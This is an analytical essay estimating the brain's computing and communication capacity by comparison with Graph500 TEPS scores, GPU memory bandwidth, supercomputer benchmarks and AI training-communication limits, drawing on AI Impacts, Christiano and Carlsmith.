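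In mid-June 2026, Graph 500's *Executive Committee* page still listed November 2025 as the latest list. Graph 500 had given 1 June as the deadline for the next round of entries, and a newer list may have raised the record since.

Much of the progress came from better programs. RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, first used the whole machine for the benchmark in November 2020 and scored 1.03 × 10^14 traversed edges per second. Four years later, the score had doubled on slightly fewer processors. One improvement, which the Japanese telecommunications company NTT (2024) calls Forest Pruning, raised the score by about 20%. Some parts of the graph are trees, which branch without forming loops, so each vertex in them can be reached by only one route. The program finds these trees beforehand, searches the rest of the graph, and then attaches the trees to the result.

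The Dallas result shows a similar effect. An entry from the same data centre in June 2025 used half as many nodes (individual computers in a cluster) and scored 1.27 × 10^14. Doubling the hardware would at best have doubled the score, but it rose by a factor of 3.2. Software can evidently change a TEPS score by a factor of two or so on the same equipment. That uncertainty is small next to the 36-fold range for the brain, but it matters when interpreting trends, because part of the apparent growth in communication hardware comes from programmers getting better at this one task.

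### The 2015 cost forecast

AI Impacts also calculated when a computer that matched the brain's TEPS would cost $100 per hour, and so compete with a person who costs that much. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* put the price of a billion TEPS on a powerful supercomputer at about $0.26 per hour, counting only hardware and energy. At that price, matching the brain's TEPS cost between $4,700 and $170,000 per hour. AI Impacts assumed that the TEPS available per dollar would grow tenfold every four years.

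For the low estimate, the price had to fall by a factor of 47. At a tenfold fall every four years, that would take 6.7 years (the base-ten logarithm of 47, which is 1.67, times four). For the high estimate, the price had to fall by a factor of 1,700, which would take 12.9 years. AI Impacts gave its best guess as seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029, and described it as highly uncertain.

The H100 record provides a check on the forecast. Each GPU contributed about 50 billion TEPS, so matching the low estimate would take 360 GPUs and matching the high estimate about 12,800. For the total to fall to $100 per hour, each GPU would have to rent for 28 cents per hour in the low case and 0.8 cents in the high case. NVIDIA does not give the cost of its run, so the table below uses three assumed rental prices. The table also assumes that the rent covers a share of the network and that the speed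 per GPU is the same at any cluster size.

| Assumed rent for one H100, per hour | A billion TEPS, per hour | Brain, low estimate | Brain, high estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $0.02 | $360 | $13,000 |
| $2 | $0.04 | $720 | $26,000 |
| $4 | $0.08 | $1,440 | $51,000 |

With H100s renting at $2 per hour, the price of TEPS fell by a factor of 6.5 between May 2015 and November 2025, or tenfold every 13 years instead of the forecast four. The forecast implied a fall by a factor of about 420 over the same period, which would require H100s to rent for three cents per hour. On these figures, more than three years after the low estimate was forecast to cost $100 per hour, it still cost several times that. For the high estimate to reach $100 per hour by its forecast date in 2029, the price would have to fall by a further factor of 250.

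The two prices are not quite comparable, because a rental price covers buildings, staff and profit, which the 2015 figure left out. Chips newer than the H100 may also offer cheaper TEPS. Neither factor is likely to explain a 65-fold shortfall.

AI Impacts had too few TEPS results in 2015 to see a long-term trend, so it inferred the growth rate from the relationship between TEPS and floating-point speed. The slow fall in price is consistent with its suspicion that communication is harder to improve than arithmetic. But two price points are weak evidence, and the floating-point growth rate it relied on may itself have been too optimistic.

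The forecast looks much better if scores on small graphs count. Graph 500's June 2025 list includes a single 64-core server, Tianhe-HNU, with 1.8 × 10^12 TEPS. Ten of these would match the low estimate for the brain. Together they would cost more than $100 per hour over three years only if each server cost more than $260,000, which is far above the usual price.

Tianhe-HNU searched a graph with only about a billion edges, while a brain has well over 100,000 times as many synapses. The server must also have skipped most of the edges counted in its score of 1.8 × 10^12 edges per second. At four bytes per edge, reading them all would require about 7.2 × 10^12 bytes per second, eight times the 9 × 10^11 that a V100's memory can supply.

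### Skipped edges and missing weights

A search can skip edges because one edge is enough to show that it can reach a vertex. Green writes that switching direction can avoid 90% of the edges in graphs like these, and that TEPS is therefore not an accurate count of traversals. Forest Pruning saves work for a related reason. Neither shortcut would work in a simulation of the brain, because a neuron adds up the signals from all its active synapses and each signal can affect whether it fires.

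This difference inflates the computer's score, perhaps by a factor of ten. If the H100 cluster skipped 90% of its edges, it followed about 4 × 10^13 per second. That is still twice the low estimate for the brain, but only a sixteenth of the high one. AI Impacts describes the benchmark as sending information across every edge, so its comparison doesn't account for skipping.

A smaller difference has the opposite effect. Edges in the benchmark run in both directions, so a plain search checks each edge from both ends, but the benchmark counts it only once. A synapse carries signals one way, so a simulation needs to follow it only once per spike.

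Green's own program, which uses the plain method and skips no edges, followed more than 300 billion edges per second on a server with 16 V100s. Sixty such servers would match the low estimate for the brain if they could work together without losing speed. Real clusters do lose speed, so more servers would be needed, but the low estimate was within reach of 2021 hardware even when counting only the edges actually followed.

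The edges in a breadth-first search also have no weights, whereas a simulation has to read each synapse's weight and add it to the receiving neuron's voltage. In the benchmark's format, a vertex number takes at least 48 bits and a weight takes another 32, so including weights makes a list of neighbours about two thirds longer. Reading it should take less than twice as long.

AI Impacts reached a similar figure in reply to a related objection. It assumed that following an edge is equivalent to sending a spike, but acknowledged that a spike might carry more information because its timing can vary. One of its researchers expected this to make a difference of less than about a factor of two, since finer timing adds few bits. The reply covers the information carried by the spike and does not mention the weight stored at the synapse, but both add only a modest amount of data.

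Weights matter more because they rule out most of the shortcuts. Graph500 has a second test in which every edge has a random weight, or length, and the program must find the shortest route to each vertex. *Scaling Graph 500 SSSP to 140 Trillion Edges* reports a score of 7.6 × 10^12 TEPS on a machine with more than 40 million processor cores. Fugaku searched an unweighted graph of the same size 27 times as fast.

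The shortest-route score is less than half the low estimate for the brain, but it probably understates how fast the machine could run a simulation. A program that looks for shortest routes may follow the same edge several times as it finds better routes, but the benchmark counts that edge only once. A simulation that adds up weights doesn't repeat work this way. Its speed on the same hardware would probably be between the two scores.

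### Graph size and local wiring

The brain has five to nine times as many synapses as the H100 record graph had edges. AI Impacts argues that the size of the graph should have little effect on speed. It expects the work required for a search to grow as the number of edges times its logarithm, because the number that identifies an edge gets longer as the graph grows. By that rule, following an edge in a graph as large as the brain would take 5 to 7% longer than in the record graph.

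The size of the graph matters much more for memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing 1.8 × 10^14 synapses at even four bytes each would take 9,000 of them, 25 times as many as the low estimate requires for speed. Anyone renting H100s to run a brain-sized graph at the low firing rate would therefore pay mostly for memory, and the prices in the table above would be much too low.

Some existing machines are large enough to search a graph comparable in size to the brain's network of synapses. *Scaling Graph Traversal to 281 Trillion Edges with 40 Million Cores* describes a search on New Sunway, a Chinese supercomputer with nearly 10 petabytes of memory. The graph's 281 trillion edges fall within AI Impacts' range for the number of synapses in the brain.

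The benchmark graphs also differ from the brain in shape. The largest ones in 2015 had about twenty times as many vertices as the brain has neurons, but neurons average 3,600 to 6,400 connections each, incoming and outgoing, while vertices average 32. AI Impacts replies that ten connected vertices with ten links each behave much like a single vertex with about ninety links. The number of edges and how often signals cross them should therefore matter more than how the edges are divided among vertices. This is plausible for the total amount of work, but we can infer little from it about how the work spreads across a machine.

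Local wiring makes the brain easier for a computer to handle than the benchmark graph. Bader and colleagues require the vertices to be shuffled so that no program can benefit from keeping neighbours together. When a random graph is spread over 8,192 GPUs, nearly every edge joins vertices on different GPUs. If the brain's neurons were spread over the same cluster, each GPU would hold about 12 million of them, close to the ten million neighbours that Christiano used for his short-distance figure. He estimated that only about a hundredth as much traffic travels across the whole brain. If each GPU held a block of neighbouring neurons, those near the boundary would still send many spikes to the next block, but most deliveries could stay inside one GPU.

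AI Impacts likewise regards a random graph as a particularly difficult case and thinks that a graph with more local connections behaves like a smaller one. It would help a computer further if the brain used its short connections more often than its long ones, but AI Impacts knows of no particular reason to expect this.

The benefit of local wiring is hard to measure from benchmark results. Green observes that searches can lose a factor of ten in performance when they spread over several computers. Good placement can at most recover that loss, which suggests that the benefit is no more than roughly tenfold. Computers gain about as much from skipping edges, so the two errors may largely cancel.

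### Rounds and deadlines

A search visits each part of the graph once and then stops. According to Green, it finds most of the vertices in two or three rounds. The record search took about 85 milliseconds, so its largest rounds probably lasted tens of milliseconds each. The order of the messages within a round doesn't matter, so the NVIDIA team had the GPUs combine many small messages into larger ones, which use the network more efficiently.

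Spikes between nearby neurons arrive after about a millisecond, so a computer that keeps pace with the brain has to exchange spikes roughly a thousand times per second. It would go through about 85 rounds in the 85 milliseconds that the record search took. Each round would contain far fewer messages than a round of the search, so the fixed delay of sending a message would take up a larger share of the time. Spikes on long connections may take ten milliseconds or more, so the computer could exchange those less often.

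This difference favours the computer, but TEPS scores can't be used to estimate its size because they measure throughput, not how long each message takes to arrive. AI Impacts does not include latency among its assumptions. Brain-scale simulations are a more direct test because they fall behind if messages arrive late.

The brain's constant reuse of the same connections also helps a computer simulating it, which can lay out the graph once and use it indefinitely. Fugaku spent 6,788 seconds, nearly two hours, constructing the graph for searches that took 0.69 seconds each. The TEPS score excludes construction time, which makes it very misleading for someone who wants a single answer from a new graph but is reasonable for a simulation that runs for days on fixed wiring. A simulation that also grew and removed synapses would need to repeat some of the construction.

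Like Christiano's totals, the brain's score leaves out signals within neurons. AI Impacts acknowledges this but argues that communication is most likely to be a bottleneck over long distances. However, most of the synaptic events in its total happen close to the neuron that fired, so the score mostly reflects short-distance communication.

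## Evidence that data movement limits computers and AI hardware

The Graph500 benchmark involves almost no arithmetic, so a computer running it spends nearly all its time moving data. Other programs perform anywhere from less than one to thousands of operations per byte they fetch. This ratio largely determines whether faster memory or a faster processor would speed them up.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

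A processor's arithmetic units work on numbers held in small, fast memories on the same chip. Most data sits in separate memory chips, and the arithmetic units wait if it arrives too slowly. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the memory wall in 1995. Gholami, Yao and colleagues retell Wulf and McKee's argument in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). Suppose a processor does one operation per cycle, finds 80% of its data on the chip and has to fetch the other 20% from main memory. It then needs one fetch every five cycles. If a fetch takes more than five cycles, memory limits the processor's speed, however fast its arithmetic is.

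The arithmetic intensity of a task is the number of floating-point operations it performs divided by the number of bytes it moves to or from memory. The roofline model uses this ratio to predict the highest speed a chip can reach:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line slopes upwards and then runs flat. Tasks on the slope are memory-bound, while arithmetic limits those on the flat part.

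Rubin, a GPU that NVIDIA began selling in 2026, can perform 1.75 × 10^16 operations per second on the 8-bit numbers common in AI. Its memory supplies 1.92 × 10^13 bytes per second. A task therefore has to perform at least 911 operations per byte from memory to use Rubin's full arithmetic capacity, compared with the roughly 100 that Christiano assumed for the V100.

Multiplying two large matrices easily meets this requirement. If each matrix has 16,384 rows and columns, the product takes 8.8 × 10^12 operations. The chip has to move 8.1 × 10^8 bytes to read both matrices and write the result, if it moves each number only once. The intensity is about 10,900 operations per byte, so Rubin can run at its arithmetic peak and finish in 0.5 milliseconds. Moving the data takes 0.04 milliseconds, and the chip can do that while it calculates.

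Generating text for one user, by contrast, takes few operations per byte. A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, it multiplies every weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per weight. A model with 100 billion one-byte weights therefore performs two operations per byte. At that intensity, Rubin can reach only 3.8 × 10^13 operations per second, or 0.2% of its peak. Reading the weights takes 5.2 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.01 milliseconds, so the user gets about 190 tokens per second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not noticeably increase that rate.

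Gholami and colleagues measured this effect on an Intel processor with two older language models of nearly the same size. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. The two performed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length they tried because it had to read its weights again for each token. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) find a similar difference within a single chatbot reply, where arithmetic often limits how fast the model reads the user's prompt and memory limits how fast it writes the answer.

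### Arithmetic has outgrown memory and links

According to Gholami and colleagues, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 60,000-fold over about 20 years, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 30-fold. Every two years, they grew by factors of 3.0, 1.6 and 1.4, respectively. Part of the growth in arithmetic speed came from using less precise numbers, which are easier to multiply, but the gap also widened at constant precision. Ma and Patterson report that NVIDIA's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

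The table extends the comparison to 2026. Most of the speeds for the three older chips come from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). The link speeds for the A100 and H100 come from GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*.

| Chip | Precision | Operations per second | Memory, bytes per second | Links to nearby chips, bytes per second | Operations per byte of memory traffic |
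| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 (2017) | 16-bit | 1.25 × 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 | 139 |
| A100 (2020) | 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^11 | 201 |
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 3.35 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^11 | 296 |
| H100 (2022) | 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 3.35 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^11 | 591 |
| Rubin (2026) | 16-bit | 4.0 × 10^15 | 1.92 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^12 | 208 |
| Rubin (2026) | 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 1.92 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^12 | 911 |

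From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic became 8.8 times faster, memory 5.7 times and links 3.3 times, which is the order that Gholami and colleagues describe. But 16-bit arithmetic became only four times faster, less than memory did, so a program that needs 16-bit numbers is less likely to run short of data on Rubin than on an H100. The gap between arithmetic and memory has widened since 2022 only for programs that can use lower precision. With 4-bit numbers, the B200, the generation before Rubin, could do about 1,100 operations per byte, calculated from the figures in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and Rubin can do about 1,800.

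The slower network that joins separate machines has also caught up somewhat. Each V100 could send about 6 gigabytes per second over it, and each Rubin can send 225. This 36-fold increase is slightly more than the 32-fold increase in 16-bit arithmetic over the same period.

Memory bandwidth is expensive to add. AI chips use stacks of memory placed next to the processor, and Ma and Patterson report that the price per unit of bandwidth from these stacks rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. The price of bandwidth from ordinary computer memory fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. In a conventional flat layout, connections to memory must also fit along the chip's edge, whereas arithmetic units can fill its whole area.

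*Co-Fabric* (2026), a paper on linking AI chips, calls the memory wall the main limit on the performance of large AI systems. Buyers have responded to this limit. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on their memory and links as well as their arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

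### The energy of moving a bit

One of the newest memory stacks delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second and uses 40 watts, according to rough figures from Ma and Patterson. That is about 3 picojoules per bit (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules), or 24 picojoules for an 8-bit number. Ordinary server memory uses nearly ten times as much energy per bit. According to NVIDIA's specification, a 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin chips performs 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, which is 0.14 picojoules per operation. Fetching an 8-bit number from the newer memory therefore takes as much energy as about 170 operations on it.

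The true ratio is higher, because the figure of 0.14 picojoules includes the energy for the memory, the network and cooling, but it is still far below the 64,000 that Wu and colleagues cite for fetching and adding 32-bit numbers. Most of the difference arises because their figure for arithmetic counts only the energy of the addition itself. The rest comes from more efficient memory.

The share of energy that goes to moving data depends on arithmetic intensity, just as speed does. When Rubin generates text for one user, fetching each weight takes 24 picojoules and the two operations on it take about 0.3. In the large matrix product, the 10,900 operations per byte take over 1,500 picojoules, so memory traffic accounts for a negligible share of the energy.

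### Supercomputers on dense and sparse problems

Supercomputer rankings show the same effect on whole machines. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a dense system of equations, in which every unknown appears in every equation. Solving it is mostly matrix multiplication, which lets a program reuse each number many times once it is on the chip.

A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), solves a sparse system, in which almost all the coefficients are zero. Many simulations in physics and engineering lead to such systems. The program goes through the coefficients repeatedly, and when it multiplies by the matrix, it uses each one for one multiplication and one addition. A 64-bit coefficient takes up eight bytes, so the intensity is at most a quarter of an operation per byte. The processors also exchange values with their neighbours and add up totals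 across the whole machine, which tests the network.

The scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). A petaflop/s is 10^15 floating-point operations per second.

| Machine | Dense problem (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as a share of the dense score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
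| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists LineShine's theoretical peak as 2,736 petaflop/s, so the machine reached 80% of its peak on the dense problem and 0.8% on the sparse one. It still led both rankings on the November 2026 list (TOP500, 2026).

Supercomputers have made little progress on sparse problems since Fugaku, which also led Graph500 for years. HPCG (2025) reports that Fugaku held first place on the sparse test from June 2020 until El Capitan overtook it. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on the dense problem but only 1.4 times as fast on the sparse one, so most of the arithmetic capacity added since 2020 would have been of little use to an engineer with a sparse problem.

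A well-designed machine can score 1%, because arithmetic units are cheap compared with memory bandwidth and many of a supercomputer's users have dense problems. The test also uses both memory and the network heavily, so it can't separate their effects.

### How AI training divides its work

Training a large language model takes many thousands of GPUs, which have to keep exchanging results. In each training step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model, calculate how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions (the gradient), and update the weights. Training repeats this step many times.

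In their paper for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways to divide a step among GPUs. In the table, N is the number of weights, b the number of tokens in the batch, d the width of a layer's input, L the number of blocks of layers, and n the number of parts the work is split into.

| Method | What each GPU handles | What the GPUs send | Numbers sent per step | Example |
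| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | A share of the batch | Gradients for every weight, once per step | 2N(n − 1) | 1.0 × 10^13 |
| Pipeline | A few consecutive blocks | The output of one group of blocks, which the next group needs | 2bd(n − 1) | 5.6 × 10^11 |
| Tensor | A slice of every weight matrix | Partial results, around each multiplication | 4Lbd(n − 1) | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| Expert | Some of the model's alternative sub-networks, or experts | Outputs for tokens whose next expert is on another GPU | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n | 6.9 × 10^12 |

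The example model has 80 billion weights in 100 blocks, a layer width of 10,000 and a batch of 4 million tokens. It is divided across 4,096 GPUs in the same way as the language model Falcon-180B, with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor splitting. The last row shows the extra traffic if a model of the same shape also had experts on eight groups of GPUs.

Tensor splitting sends 11 times as much as data splitting in this example and 200 times as much as pipeline splitting, so engineers usually confine it to GPUs with fast direct links. With many slices, cutting the matrices in both directions sends less, and the traffic then grows only as the square root of n. Pipeline splitting sends little but leaves GPUs idle while they wait for earlier blocks to finish. Engineers reduce the waiting by dividing the batch into smaller pieces that follow one another through the pipeline, which makes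 each matrix multiplication smaller.

Each method produces more traffic as it splits the work into more parts. The number of GPUs is the product of the numbers of parts, so combining the methods lets each use fewer parts and produces much less traffic than relying on one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a cluster with 16 times as many GPUs should use about twice as much data splitting, twice as much pipeline splitting and four times as much tensor splitting.

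### Where communication would limit training

If the model and batch stay the same, adding GPUs gives each one a smaller piece of each matrix multiplication. Smaller pieces have lower arithmetic intensity, because halving the sides of a square matrix cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only four. On an H100 with 8-bit numbers, multiplying square matrices less than about 900 wide is memory-bound.

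Larger models make this harder to avoid. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many tokens and 100 times as much arithmetic. If the batch doesn't grow, it also needs ten times as many steps. To finish training in the same three months, the hardware has to complete each step in a tenth of the time, even though each step requires ten times as much arithmetic.

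Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s in groups of eight. When a run exceeds 2 × 10^28 operations in total, each GPU's speed falls below 80% of what it could sustain alone. The limit for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10^28, because arithmetic speed improved more from the A100 to the H100 than memory and network did.

Buying more GPUs can push a run past this point at a lower efficiency, but delays in sending messages eventually impose an absolute limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives it as follows. A step passes forwards and backwards through L blocks with two multiplications each. If each multiplication takes at least t seconds, including the exchange of results, a step takes at least 4Lt. A run with N weights and b tokens per batch needs 20N/b steps, so

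N ≤ (training time × b) / (80 × L × t).

With 120 blocks, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds, a training step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. About 1.8 billion steps fit into three months, enough to train a model with roughly 400 trillion weights. This would take 2 × 10^31 operations.

Training runs have not yet reached either limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the largest known run had used about 5 × 10^26 operations and that the number used in such runs grows about fivefold per year. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on LessWrong, suggests about 10^27 for two leading models of 2026. At that growth rate, runs would go from 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 operations in nearly two years.

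The limit has probably risen since 2024. Rubin chips are connected by fast direct links in racks of 72, instead of groups of eight. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the maximum size of an efficient run grows as the square of the work each group can do per second, provided that its network is fast enough. Rubin's specifications put the bandwidth limit at 5 × 10^30 or more, but message delays would reduce efficiency sooner, at about 3 × 10^30. The formula is reliable only to within a factor of ten to a hundred, and it gave higher limits than the full simulation for faster links. In the simulation, connecting all H100s at the speed of their direct links raised the limit to only 4 × 10^29. Also reducing every delay tenfold raised it to 5 × 10^31.

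Longer training runs would help too. By the same formula, tripling the time allows nine times as much computation, and Epoch AI expects the longest runs to last about nine months by around 2027. Other shortages may limit training sooner. Epoch AI's 2024 article *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that electricity would run short first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. At the H100 rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10^30 operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

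### Larger batches

The calculation depends even more on the batch size, which has nothing to do with hardware. Doubling the batch gives the GPUs twice as much arithmetic for each exchange of gradients. It also halves the number of steps, but only up to a critical batch size. Each batch gives an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights, and once that estimate is accurate, more text hardly improves it.

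Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows as the cube root of the number of weights. In a paper that appeared just before theirs, Zhang and colleagues found faster growth, with the critical size equal to 17.75 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For a run of 2 × 10^28 operations, this formula gives batches of about 100 million tokens. Epoch AI calculates that, under this formula, efficiency would drop at about 3 × 10^30 operations instead of 2 × 10^28.

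Later work supports the faster growth. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that the critical batch size rises as a power of the number of training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the relationship between batch size and the number of steps depends on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size. Larger models usually train on more data, so their batches can grow too. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that the critical size increases during a run, so a fixed batch size misses some of the possible gain. All these results come from runs much smaller than those near the limit, and it is uncertain how well they hold at that scale.

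### More work per byte

Batches also help with generating text, because a chip that serves many users at once can read each weight once and apply it to everyone's next token. With n users, the intensity rises from 2 to 2n operations per byte, so about 460 users would be enough to fully use Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic.

In practice it takes more, because the model also stores data about each user's conversation and has to read that data for every new token. Users can't share this data, and it grows with the conversation. Models with many experts also make sharing harder. If each token uses one of 256 experts, only about one user in 256 needs a particular expert's weights at any moment. Ma and Patterson also point out that users want quick answers, which limits how long a system can wait to assemble a large batch. Once a model is spread over many chips, the messages between chips are small and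 frequent, and their delay matters more than bandwidth.

Storing weights in fewer bits reduces the data to fetch. Gholami and colleagues report that 4-bit weights can make a model up to eight times smaller and faster with little loss of accuracy. But lower precision also speeds up arithmetic, so data movement may still limit performance. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights doubles Rubin's speed for a single user, but it also increases the width that square matrices need to keep the arithmetic units busy, from 625 to about 1,370.

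Training programs can also save memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later. This cuts the memory needed by up to a factor of five but requires 20% more arithmetic. A large on-chip memory, or cache, avoids repeated fetches of the same data. Ordinary processors have better caches than GPUs, and Gholami and colleagues say that they perform much better on bandwidth-limited problems despite having about a tenth of the peak arithmetic speed. Cerebras and Groq built chips that kept the whole model in on-chip memory, but language models outgrew that memory and both companies had to add external memory.

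Changing the model can remove the data-movement bottleneck. Diffusion models generate all the tokens of a passage at once and refine them over several rounds, so each weight fetched is used for many tokens. Ma and Patterson list diffusion as the only recent trend in language models that increases demand for arithmetic alone.

Simulations of a single brain have fewer such options. A simulation uses each synaptic weight it fetches for a single addition. Several copies of the same brain could share fetched weights, but only when the same neuron fires in more than one copy at the same time step. A neuron that spikes once per second fires in one out of a thousand one-millisecond steps. If the copies fired independently, it would take about 1,600 of them to use each fetched weight twice on average.

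## Inferring the brain's operations from compute-to-bandwidth ratios

Engineers know how many operations a computer can perform for each byte it moves. If the brain has a similar ratio, an estimate of its traffic also gives an estimate of its operations, without any theory of what neurons compute. Carlsmith's communication method makes this inference:

1. The brain moves X bytes per second, or its spikes cross X synapses per second.
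2. Machines that move X perform about Y operations per second.
3. Y operations per second are therefore probably enough to match the brain's performance.

The conclusion is only about how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks. A computer might do them differently, with fewer operations than the brain uses. The argument is weakest where it applies compute-to-bandwidth ratios from machines to brains, which requires some reason to expect similar ratios in both.

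### Two reasons to expect similar ratios

Christiano gives two reasons for this inference in his conversations with Open Philanthropy. One requires almost no knowledge of either system. If two computers are comparable in communication, and nobody can measure how they compare in anything else, the median guess should be that they are comparable in computation too. Carlsmith gives the example of two cooks whose cheesecake crusts are about equally good. If we know nothing else about them, the best guess is that their fillings are about equally good too, because each cook's crust and filling presumably depend on the same skill.

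The argument gives only a median guess. It implies that the brain is equally likely to have more or less computing power than the machine, and the difference could be very large. The argument also gets weaker with every further fact about the two systems, and neuroscientists and engineers know a great deal about both.

Christiano's other reason is that evolution, like a chip designer, had to divide energy and space between communication and computation, and each is more useful when there is plenty of the other. He assumes roughly logarithmic returns, so each doubling of a resource adds about the same value. The table shows how much is wasted by different ways of splitting 100 units of energy between the two, if they are equally important. Waste is measured as the cut to an evenly split budget that would lose the same amount of value.

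| Energy for communication | Energy for computation | Equivalent budget cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | none |
| 25 | 75 | 13% |
| 10 | 90 | 40% |
| 1 | 99 | 80% |

An even split is fairly safe even when one resource matters more. If doubling computation adds three times as much value as doubling communication, the best split is 25% for communication and 75% for computation, but an even split loses the equivalent of only 12% of the budget. If it adds nine times as much, the loss is 31%. Christiano also gives a rougher argument that doesn't depend on logarithms. Spending half the energy budget on communication probably provides at least half of the benefit communication could provide, and halving that share would free only enough energy to increase computation by 50%.

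The number of operations per byte depends on how much energy each operation and each byte uses, as well as on how energy is split between computation and communication. Rubin uses about as much energy to fetch one byte from memory as to perform 170 operations, so an even split would give it 170 operations per byte. In Lennie's energy budget, sending a spike along the axon and releasing transmitter use 42% of the spike's energy, and the currents in receiving neurons use 52%, so the brain's split is also close to even. If the spike carries 10 bits and 8,750 synapses pass it on, there are 7,000 synaptic events for each byte the brain sends.

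That is 40 times Rubin's ratio if a synaptic event counts as one operation, 4,000 times if it counts as a hundred, and equal to it if it counts as a fortieth. Applying the budget argument properly therefore requires deciding what counts as an operation in the brain, which the communication method was meant to avoid.

Christiano has a partial answer. He accepts that biology might have large amounts of very efficient computation. But extra computation is worth less and less if communication stays fixed, so a machine with more communication than the brain could match its performance with fewer operations. With the logarithmic returns above, ten times the communication makes up for a tenth of the computation. This helps if the brain's advantage in computation is modest, but a machine with 10^14 FLOP/s would need a million times the brain's communication to match a brain with 10^20 FLOP/s.

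The budget argument is more useful against very high estimates. If the brain performed the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s but moved only 10^11 bytes per second, it would perform a billion operations for every byte. Carlsmith notes that the brain would then apparently have worked better if it had evolved to devote less energy and volume to computation and more to communication. A defender of the high estimate would have to explain why this didn't happen, for example by showing that the brain's operations use almost no energy or volume.

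### The V100 comparison

Christiano applied the argument to a single V100 GPU. The chip moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory, ten times his estimate for short-distance communication in the brain. It moves 3 × 10^11 bytes per second to other chips, 300 times his estimate for long-distance communication. If the brain's computation is also comparable to the chip's or lower, 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

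This treats the whole V100 as an upper limit. Scaling its arithmetic down in proportion to bandwidth gives much lower numbers. The V100 performs 100 operations per byte of memory traffic, so the brain's 10^11 bytes per second would correspond to 10^13 FLOP/s. It performs 333 operations per byte sent off the chip, so the brain's 10^9 bytes per second over long distances would correspond to 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The low case for the brain's long-distance traffic, 1.2 × 10^7 bytes per second, gives 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, less than an ordinary laptop can do. That is implausibly low for the brain's capacity, which suggests that at least the ratio for links between chips does not apply to the brain.

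Besides communication, Carlsmith compares the brain with the V100 on power and memory. For memory, he assumes that synaptic weights are the brain's main store of information and counts each as about one byte, since one study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits. The table gives the number of V100s that would match the brain on each measure, and how fast that many V100s could calculate.

| Measure | Brain | One V100 | V100s to match | Their FLOP/s |
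| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-distance communication | 10^9 bytes per second | 3 × 10^11 bytes per second | 0.003 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power | 20 watts | 300 watts | 0.07 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 10^11 bytes per second | 10^12 bytes per second | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Memory | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 3,000 to 30,000 | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

The answers differ by a factor of up to ten million, so if each measure is evidence of how good a designer evolution was, the evidence conflicts badly. The cheesecake argument provides no way to weigh one measure against another.

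Comparing memory gives such a high estimate because the V100 and the brain use stored data at very different rates. A V100 can read its entire memory about 33 times per second, while a brain whose neurons fire once per second uses each synapse once per second. Three thousand V100s would therefore have enough memory for the low synapse count, but their bandwidth would be 30,000 times Christiano's figure for the brain's short-distance traffic. A machine well suited to running a brain would have more memory and less of everything else, and its arithmetic speed would be well below 3 × 10^17.

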